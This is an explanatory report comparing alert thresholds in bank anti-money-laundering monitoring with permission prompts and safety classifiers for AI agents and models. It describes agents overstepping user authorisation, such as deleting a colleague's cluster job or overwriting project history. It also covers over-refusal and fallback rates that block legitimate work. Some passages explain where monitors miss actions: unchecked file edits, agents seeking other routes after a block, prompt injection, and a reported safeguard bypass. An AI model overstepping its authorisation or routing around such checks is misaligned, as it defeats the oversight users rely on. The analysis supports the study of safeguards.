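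More alerts would not have been enough without proper investigations. In April 2011, SearchSpace raised an alert about cash withdrawals from an account connected to the brother of Scott Tucker, whose payday lending companies were among the bank's most valuable customers in Kansas City. An analyst sent questions to the branch, where an employee replied that he was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship". With the 30-day deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert without getting an explanation for the withdrawals or filing a report. The bank did not report Tucker until prosecutors sent it a subpoena in November 2013. A federal court convicted him in 2017 of racketeering, wire fraud and money laundering.

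### Penalties for the bank and one of its managers

U.S. Bancorp agreed to pay $528 million, made up of a $453 million forfeiture and a $75 million penalty from the OCC, according to the Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. FinCEN set its own penalty at $185 million but required only $70 million beyond the payments under the criminal settlement. Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018) puts the total at $613 million, including a further penalty from the Federal Reserve. The settlements also covered the bank's handling of Tucker, its unmonitored Western Union transfers and more than 5,000 inaccurate reports about cash transactions, so the total doesn't show how seriously the authorities took the alert caps alone.

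By the time of the settlement, the bank had spent more than $200 million improving its programme. It employed 228 people whose work included investigating alerts, compared with 32 investigators in 2012.

In 2020, FinCEN held Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, personally liable for failing to prevent the violations and imposed a $450,000 penalty, far less than the bank paid. It found that two subordinates had told him the caps made the monitoring system inadequate. He had also received internal memos about the overstretched staff, and the OCC had warned the bank several times. His failure to act on the staff shortage was one of the reasons for the penalty.

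### The case for fewer alerts

Even among the alerts that U.S. Bank should have investigated, most were probably false. The review of past transactions produced about nine reports for every 100 alerts, though the share of useful alerts could be somewhat higher because several alerts may have led to a single report.

The bank also could not have investigated every alert with the staff it had. In June 2013, 57,000 customers had wire alerts. If the 32 investigators the bank employed in 2012 had reviewed them all that month, each would have had nearly 90 customers per working day, or about five minutes per customer. That is too little time to understand a complicated set of transfers, so the bank needed a way to choose which customers to review.

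The government's documents allow such choices in principle. The Department of Justice describes an effective programme as "risk-based", and expects managers to test their alert thresholds and record why these suit the bank's risks. A bank can therefore raise a threshold if it finds that the alerts it would lose almost never lead to a report. U.S. Bank had found the opposite, and FinCEN had already told banks that it considered caps based on staffing reckless.

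The bank's stated reason for cutting Security Blanket alerts was stronger than its reason for ending the tests. Keeping the cap at 1,000 would have meant up to 16,500 more investigations between April 2006 and December 2008. The consultant estimated that these would have led to 561 additional reports, or about one for every 30 investigations. The bank's tests on Queries later found that at least about one case in three was reportable, even below the threshold. Moving investigators from the Security Blanket to Queries could therefore have caught more suspicious activity with the same staff. But the bank undermined this argument by also capping its busiest Queries.

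Staffing has to affect any threshold in the short run. A hospital can't train more nurses in the first weeks of a pandemic, so a temporary limit on alerts may be its best option. But U.S. Bank had years to hire investigators, and its later expansion shows it could have employed many more.

### TD Bank and the flat budget

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had no explicit cap on alerts like U.S. Bank's, but it kept its compliance spending roughly flat. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money laundering programme. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) gives the most detailed account of how the flat spending affected its alerts, though TD admitted only the facts in its plea agreements.

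Two senior managers at TD listed developing the programme within a "flat cost paradigm" as an "accomplishment". From 2017 to 2019, the bank's assets grew much faster than its spending on the programme. At first, the shortage was visible in the backlog of alerts, which exceeded 70,000 in 2018, and internal reports to the board marked the investigation teams as "red". The bank cleared the backlog in 2020, after it hired more staff, paid for overtime and changed some of its procedures.

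TD also avoided changes that would create more alerts. When managers discussed which high-risk countries the software should monitor, they approved only changes that would not increase false positives. Staff could therefore remove countries that had become less risky but could not add new ones. In 2020, TD dropped a plan to apply some of its terrorist-financing rules to the payment service Zelle because the rules would have produced too many alerts. It planned a separate rule for Zelle instead, but did not introduce it until February 2023.

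The largest gaps were in which transactions the software monitored. ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* reports that 92% of TD's transactions, worth about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Because the software never checked these transactions, below-threshold sampling could not have found suspicious activity among them.

So a fixed budget can have much the same effect as a cap on alerts. It may even do more damage, because managers can avoid extra alerts by leaving whole categories of transactions unmonitored. But TD had other problems too. It froze changes to its monitoring rules during two long software projects, and it gave some senior jobs to people with no experience of preventing money laundering. FinCEN blames much of this on underinvestment, but also on poor planning and oversight. One bank's failure can't show how often other banks keep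 their spending flat and still monitor their customers well, for example by using better software.

In 2023, TD compared its old software with the replacement it was preparing. The new system would cover an additional $220 billion of transactions a month, and TD estimated that it would need almost three times as many staff to handle the alerts. TD began to address the gap only after a regulator learned of it.

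## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent's alerts usually go to the programmer who gave it the task and wants it finished, whereas U.S. Bank and TD Bank employed investigators to deal with theirs. Claude Code originally asked users to approve almost every action that could change something. By August 2026 users were approving 97% of these requests, and Anthropic made an automated check the default instead.

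### One request for every command

*Auto mode for Claude Code*, the March 2026 post in which Anthropic introduced the automated check, describes the old default as deliberately cautious. Claude Code asked before it changed any file or ran any shell command, a typed instruction that can do anything from listing files to erasing a disk. It also needed permission to read files outside the folder it started in, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of deployed agents. Each request was a deferral, because the agent waited for the user to decide.

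This design works if the user reads every request carefully and understands what the command will do. But users got the same kind of request for running a project's tests as for deleting a database, and a long task can involve hundreds of commands. Users also had to stay available throughout a large job to answer the requests.

Users could reduce the number of permission requests by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. But they had to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and any task that needed the network broke the isolation. It was easier to write an allow-rule, which lets commands of a certain kind run without a request, and easier still to start Claude Code in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

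### Signs that approval became a habit

Approval fatigue is alert fatigue in people who have to keep approving requests. Anthropic cited it when it first described auto mode, its automated check, and reported that users accepted 93% of requests. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

Approval rates of 93% and 97% don't prove that users had stopped reading the requests. If 3% of requests are for something the user doesn't want, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97%. The rise from 93% could mean that users became less attentive or that the agent made fewer bad requests. Users rejected plans much more often, 39% of the time, but that doesn't settle the question either, because plans are easier to improve on.

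Users' settings are better evidence, because they show people removing the requests altogether. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. If these are shares of all users, as Anthropic's wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule let the agent do practically anything. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, which is consistent with a quarter of interactive sessions starting with the checks bypassed.

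Users may not recognise that an allow-rule is a form of suppression. Someone tired of approving test runs clicks "don't ask again", and the rule still applies when the agent later does something different. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as silently widening what the user trusts.

Programmers describe their habits more favourably. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 107 others about permission requests. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true share is probably higher.

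In the survey, about 77% also said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% when a request was unexpected. If these answers are accurate, users could approve most requests and still judge the few that matter well, a possibility Anthropic tested directly.

### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran if they did. Anthropic also tested auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

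The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped on its own. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, for which a second check would have been most useful.

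Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits the idea of a limited supply of attention, which Turan modelled with a simulated reviewer. But that reviewer catches everything at first and still catches 20% when exhausted, which is more than the real testers caught even at the start. If the testers had never tired, they would still have approved about five in six dangerous commands, so breaks and shorter sessions could have fixed only a small part of the problem.

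The decline is also less certain than it looks because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Randomizing when the dangerous command appeared would reduce this problem, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the timing.

There are larger reasons for caution. Anthropic designed the study, built the classifier and sells the product. Its post gives no examples of the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked during the study, and blocking everything would have earned a perfect score. The testers were working on an artificial codebase and had nothing of their own to lose, so they had much less reason to stop a dangerous command than a programmer who sees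 one that would delete her own team's database. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care.

An independent experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) produced a very different number. People with no software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people whose approval was required for every action blocked 59.6% of those seven on average. They treated the seven differently, with 88% approving an unrequested phone call to the airport but only 21% approving a public post saying that the user was travelling.

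Yan's participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions they judged were out of bounds, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a session. People miss more targets when targets are rare. Yan's descriptions were also in plain language, and the supervision took less than two and a half minutes on average. Together, the two experiments suggest that people can judge an agent's actions when the requests are few and clear, but they don't show how much of the difference in results came from the wording, the length of the session or the number of bad actions.

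Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study, because users chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm however well people reviewed them.

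### How auto mode decides

In a case Anthropic reports from its own incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent looked up the jobs running on a shared computer cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and issued a command to delete it.

When the user switches to auto mode, Claude Code sets aside any allow-rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a tool that tidies up code, stay in force. The command to delete a job is neither a read nor an edit inside the project, so it goes to the classifier.

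Before that, the agent reads the list of jobs. A separate program scans everything the agent reads for prompt injection and adds a warning to any text that looks suspicious.

The classifier then compares the deletion with more than 20 rules about what to block, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, using things the agent has no reason to trust, and interfering with other people's work. The rules have a short list of exceptions. By default, the classifier trusts only the current project, but a company can add its own storage and services.

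The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether it would help with the task. If a user writes "cancel my job" without identifying the job, the agent may pick a colleague's by mistake, so the classifier should block the command. If both the quick first stage and the slower second stage flag it, the agent has to find a safer approach, such as asking the user which job to cancel.

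The classifier doesn't receive the job list, because text from outside could contain a prompt injection attack. As a result, it can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in the list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation, but has since given the classifier selected facts, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether the destination of a code upload is public.

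When an agent hands part of its task to a second agent, the classifier checks both the instructions sent and the results returned. If it didn't check the instructions, the second agent's monitor would treat them as the user's own, and everything the second agent did would look authorised.

### What the second stage gives up

The two stages work like a low and a high threshold on the same monitor. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. For the invented company, with 20 unsafe actions among 100,000 a day, these rates would mean:

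| Per day | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | about 8,500 | about 400 |
| Unsafe actions blocked | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Unsafe actions missed | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Precision | 0.2% | 4.0% |

Each day, the second stage prevents about 8,100 false blocks and lets through about two more unsafe actions, or one for every 3,900 false blocks it prevents. After a false block, the agent usually has to make one more attempt. Wrongly deleting a production database does far more harm than 3,900 extra attempts, so this comparison alone would favour the stricter first stage.

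But frequent false blocks would also change what users do. Auto mode returns to manual approval after 20 blocks in a session. At a false-block rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions on average. The user would then go back to clicking through requests or bypassing the checks, and the monitor would no longer catch anything. This supports Anthropic's choice to accept more misses, and the company at least measured and published the increase.

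The miss rate is a rough estimate because Anthropic had only 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions. The classifier missed about nine of them, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may be worse at catching. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

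Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review), but that doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

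### Tests by outsiders

For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests deliberately vague about which systems the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Among the actions the classifier examined, it missed 70% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

These tasks are much harder than ordinary work, and Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Their more useful finding is that 37% of the 253 actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. When the usual command for a job wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. Adjusting the monitor's threshold can't catch these edits, because the monitor never scores them. TD Bank had the same problem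 on a far larger scale with transactions it didn't monitor.

The text of a command also doesn't always show what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files and rebuilding a program. A file in each project determines what the command deletes, so it deletes only temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A person or classifier that sees only the command can't tell these cases apart.

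Wu and colleagues built an alternative that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. A model then reads a short report of what changed and decides whether to keep the result or undo it. They compared it with auto mode on 682 tasks that could cause harm:

| | Tasks that ended in harm | Tasks that ended in harm when a tool hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code with a report of effects | 10.0% | 6.9% |

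The last column comes from a second set of 102 tasks, which Wu and colleagues built to suit the problem they were trying to solve. With no approval, harm occurred in 19.7% of the first set, so auto mode reduced harm only modestly. However, both the agent and the classifier in these tests were models from companies other than Anthropic, so the figures are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic ships.

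Each task in the second set also had a harmless version with the same command. Wu and colleagues' own approver blocked 61.8% of these harmless versions without the report of effects and 1% with it. Making an approver stricter would have caught more harm only by blocking more harmless work, whereas better information helped it catch more harm and block less harmless work.

Two companies tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, created artificial attacks, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs attempted 720 prompt injections against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But Anthropic's latest models resisted more than 99.9% of attacks even with the permission checks bypassed, so this test reveals little about what auto mode itself contributed.

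### When the blocks pile up

A company with many agents could count how often auto mode falls back to manual approval. It would need to count fallbacks triggered by three blocks in a row separately from those triggered by 20 blocks in a session.

If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, an agent will collect 20 false blocks in about 5,000 checked actions on average. More fallbacks after 20 total blocks may therefore just mean that sessions have become longer, which is one of auto mode's purposes. If the errors were independent, the chance of falsely blocking any three harmless actions in a row would be about one in 16 million. A rise in fallbacks after three consecutive blocks therefore probably means that agents keep pursuing a goal after a block, or that the classifier keeps misjudging the same kind of action, perhaps because nobody has listed a new company server as trusted.

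A fall in the number of blocks can be a bad sign, since agents may have found routes that the classifier doesn't check. Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a block, but the statistics may not distinguish a workaround from a safer alternative. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Anthropic offers this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing people down. But many of those blocks could equally be false alarms, and only a review of the blocked actions would show how many were.

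The fallback also gives the most doubtful sessions to the user, the reviewer who did worse in Anthropic's study. This may still be reasonable, because the classifier's main weakness is deciding what the user agreed to, which the user knows. A user who rarely gets a request, and learns that the agent has just been blocked three times, also has good reason to read carefully. Anthropic has not published how well people decide at that point.

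### The new default and its effect on output

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an optional preview. On 14 August, Anthropic started making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and by mid-November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. Nearly all of Anthropic's published tests of auto mode concern Claude Code, where users can often reverse a bad edit more easily than they could take back an email or a calendar invitation.

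Anthropic also reports that, among business customers that have adopted auto mode, people who use it submit about 25% more pull requests. These people may already have been more productive, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. Still, the figure illustrates the pressure to be useful, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to remove the permission requests even if the classifier had been no safer than users approving actions themselves. This makes independent tests more important, though it doesn't make the safety evidence wrong.

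### Replace the reviewer or help the reviewer?

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, shares Anthropic's doubts about repeated approval. In an interview reported in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he said that people who approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to nurses who stop responding after weeks of false alarms.

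Amazon instead limits what each agent can do and holds a named person responsible for it. Every agent has its own identity, so the logs show that an agent acted on behalf of a particular employee. If an agent's script causes an outage, the person who deployed it is accountable. This gives people a reason to set agents up carefully, but it can't stop a bad command that an agent has already issued. To block such commands, Amazon relies on fixed prohibitions and narrow permissions, though Brandwine admits that agents often look for another route when one is refused. He has had better results when the refusal explains what harm the action would do.

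Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept that people are reviewing agents badly but blame the way companies have designed the job. Users have to get work done and monitor the agent at the same time, while technical detail arrives faster than anyone can read it. As agents take over more of the work, users also lose the skills they need to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the models will learn to sound confident.

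Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to support the reviewer. An agent could present its changes together after each logical unit of work and require explicit confirmation only before consequential steps. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and give the job to someone who doesn't benefit from a quick approval. They could also plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike the extra friction and that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

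The tester study is strong evidence against the old design, but it doesn't settle this dispute because it compared a classifier with people who had little support. The low detection rate at the start of sessions is what Mitchell and colleagues would expect if the requests were poor. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that most approval requests in real products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 agent incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request lacked information they needed.

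Research on older software also supports better-designed prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises studies which found that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they install an app, but that the effect of security warnings depended strongly on their design. The results of Wu and colleagues are consistent with this, since a report of a command's effects helped a model tell harmful commands from harmless ones. Such a report would probably help people too, though Wu and colleagues tested only models.

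Yan's experiment suggests that a sensible design won't necessarily work. A second group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. However, the share of out-of-bounds actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed requests one at a time, the opposite of what we would expect if fewer requests made people more careful. Its members had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't test whether fewer requests help over a full working day. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

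The two sides overlap in practice. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Mitchell and colleagues want automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgment. Amazon has moved toward both. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, it added senior engineer reviews for changes made with AI after an incident that involved an AI agent's advice from an outdated internal wiki and led to lost orders. These engineers review finished changes and have the expertise to judge them, which is much closer to what Mitchell and colleagues propose than to approving commands one by one.

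The evidence favours having the classifier, rather than people, review routine commands, because people caught few of the dangerous ones and the classifier did far better on the same commands. The evidence is much weaker for also giving the classifier decisions about rare, irreversible actions. Testing that would require repeating the tester study with experienced programmers on their own projects, giving them a few requests that describe each action's effects, and comparing their decisions with the classifier's.

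## Safety classifiers that refuse or fall back to a weaker model

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an agent too often, it returns the decision to the user. That wouldn't be a sensible way to handle a request for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, because the user may be the source of the danger. AI developers therefore run classifiers that either refuse such requests or pass them to a less capable model. A false positive gives a paying customer a worse answer or none at all, which puts direct pressure on developers to reduce interventions. They have responded by making their classifiers intervene much less often, but that alone doesn't show whether a classifier has improved or is letting more harmful requests through.

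### From a request to a fallback

Suppose a programmer has repaired a security flaw and asks Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, to write a working attack to test the repair. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal numbers, screens all traffic. If the probe flags an exchange as related to cybersecurity, a separate language model also examines it, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the exchange.

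The classifier should block this request, because Anthropic doesn't want Fable 5.1 to write attacks for anyone, even for defense. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the programmer sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until she switches back. The classifiers also check files and search results, so text she didn't write can cause a fallback.

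When a classifier flags a harmless request by mistake, the user loses less if a weaker model answers than if the system refuses. A developer who uses a fallback can therefore also flag requests that are less likely to be dangerous.

Safeguards can still make a model substantially less useful. Anthropic also offers vetted organisations Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interrupted tasks that had nothing to do with cyberattacks. The weaker fallback model also isn't safer in every respect. According to paddo, every successful attack in one set of Anthropic's tests happened on that model.

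### A better classifier or a looser threshold

Imagine a developer whose model receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier refuses 5% of the harmless requests, and customers complain. The developer could retrain the classifier on examples of harmless requests that it wrongly refused, so that it tells the two kinds apart more accurately. Or it could keep the same classifier and raise the threshold. Both can produce almost the same fall in refusals:

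| Per day | Before | Better classifier | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| Harmless requests refused | 4,995 | 1,998 | 1,998 |
| Harmful requests refused | 95 | 95 | 70 |
| Share of all requests refused | 5.09% | 2.09% | 2.07% |
| Harmful requests answered | 5 | 5 | 30 |

The developer could truthfully announce 59% fewer refusals in either case. But with the looser threshold, the model answers six times as many harmful requests. The refusal rate hardly reflects this increase, because harmful requests are so rare that nearly all refusals are false positives.

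A more accurate classifier still needs a threshold. Depending on where the developer sets it, the classifier can catch more harmful requests, refuse fewer harmless ones, or do some of both.

Refusals can fall for other reasons too. The developer may start allowing a kind of request it used to block. Measured recall can then stay at 95%, because the developer no longer counts those requests as harmful. Customers with a legitimate need may move to a version with fewer safeguards, or stop asking questions they expect the model to refuse. The developer may also give the classifier more information. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "account trust signals" among the ways the company reduces false positives.

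To find the cause, the developer has to run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests, using the same definition of harm. It can also set both classifiers to refuse the same share of ordinary traffic and compare how many attacks get through.

### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic made both kinds of comparison for its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is harmful and what is allowed.

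*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version of these classifiers, developed at Anthropic. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude's website, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Running the model with them took 23.7% more computation.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported that a new production version refused only 0.05% of traffic. They tested it for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a language-model classifier, and the system then combined their scores:

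final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A fall from 0.38% to 0.05% would be a cut of 87%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured the previous generation of classifiers for their own comparison, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the cut about a third. They also paid people to attack each system, and counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attacker got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions:

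| System | Computing cost, relative to previous generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that judges question and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, costlier one if needed | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version, with a probe first | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

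Refusals and successful attacks both fell, as we would expect from a better classifier. Raising the threshold on the previous generation would have lowered refusals but let more attacks through. Cunningham and colleagues set the first two systems in the table to refuse the same share (0.1%) of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so a difference in strictness is unlikely to explain why the second did better.

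The production version is a less clear case. It refuses more traffic than the two systems before it, so a stricter threshold may account for some of its extra robustness. Attackers found only one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the test questions and the attackers' rewards between tests.

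A test on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts gives firmer evidence. When every system was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe and a small language-model classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone. Their errors overlapped less than those of two language-model classifiers, which fits the earlier point about monitors with shared blind spots.

### OpenAI's "very small portion of traffic"

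OpenAI has published much less about its cyber classifiers. It released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no figure. It acknowledged that the monitors might flag legitimate work and asked users to report mistakes.

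Users whose accounts OpenAI had restricted could regain access to the newer model by verifying their identity. OpenAI also planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on each request. That change alone could greatly reduce the number of rerouted requests, because one false positive would no longer affect everything else a user asked. It could also lower recall, depending on how much the monitors relied on an account's history.

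Identity checks can also reduce refusals. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks GPT-5.5 to demonstrate a published vulnerability to confirm a repair. The default version replies with a notice that the chat has been flagged. OpenAI offers more permissive versions to verified users, so if many security professionals verify themselves, refusals will fall even though the threshold for everyone else stays the same.

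Complaints continued after February. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a post on an independent blog about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, describes security professionals, engineers and game designers whose sessions were interrupted between May and July. On 9 July, a faulty update to Guardian, one of Codex's automated checks, made it treat routine uploads of code to private storage as attempts to steal data. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days.

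Undoing a faulty update is easier to justify than raising a threshold, because the operator returns to a version it has already used. But undoing the update doesn't show how many harmful actions the earlier version missed.

On 5 August, OpenAI changed how its cyber-capable models work with Codex's approval system. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), from the same blog, describes the change as a remedy for false positives on defensive work. The blog is unofficial and gives no rate for the complaints it describes.

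For its later models GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI may temporarily limit access while it reviews suspicious activity. It again expects this to affect "only a small portion of traffic", which could mean 2% or 0.2%. These descriptions include neither a fallback rate nor recall, so if fallbacks have fallen since February, we can't tell why.

### Fable 5 and its wide safety margin

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that it knew were too broad. At launch, requests about cybersecurity and most requests about biology and chemistry fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions and promised to reduce false positives. It later said that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

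The 5% figure, a share of sessions, isn't comparable with the 0.05% for the production Constitutional Classifiers, which is a share of individual requests. If each request had a 0.1% chance of a fallback, a session of 50 requests would have about a 5% chance of at least one. Fable 5's classifiers also covered many more subjects.

The average also hid large differences between tasks. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers had trouble evaluating the model because it kept refusing prompts or handing them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. A developer with similar tasks would have paid for Fable 5 but mostly used Opus.

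At first, Fable 5 limited its help with building advanced language models without telling the user. After AI researchers complained, Anthropic apologised and made these fallbacks visible. In a post that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, with "very few false positives". But users can't report false positives they can't see, so outsiders had little way to check this claim. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might now experience more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

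The government also pushed Anthropic toward stricter safeguards. On 12 June, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the model's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The company still trained a new classifier to block the bypass, and accepted more false positives in ordinary coding.

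Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin". It divides cyber requests into prohibited uses, high-risk uses, low-risk uses and benign ones. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the first two. They also block many low-risk requests to reduce the chance that a high-risk one gets through, and they block some benign ones by mistake.

If every request in the margin is harmless, raising the threshold a little does not reduce safety. A developer could check this by sampling the requests that the higher threshold would let through, much as U.S. Bank sampled cases just below its limit.

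### How Anthropic reduced the fallbacks

Since the launch, Anthropic has announced these changes to the Fable classifiers:

| Change in 2026 | Effect on fallbacks | Evidence about missed requests |
|---|---|---|
| July: new cyber classifier | More in routine coding, with no figure | Blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases |
| August: new biology classifier | About 85% fewer for biology | A statement that it still "generally" triggers on harmful content |
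| September: Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer for cyber, per Claude Code session | Caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's test |
| November: Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer for cyber and 40% fewer for biology | A statement that the safeguards are as robust as before |

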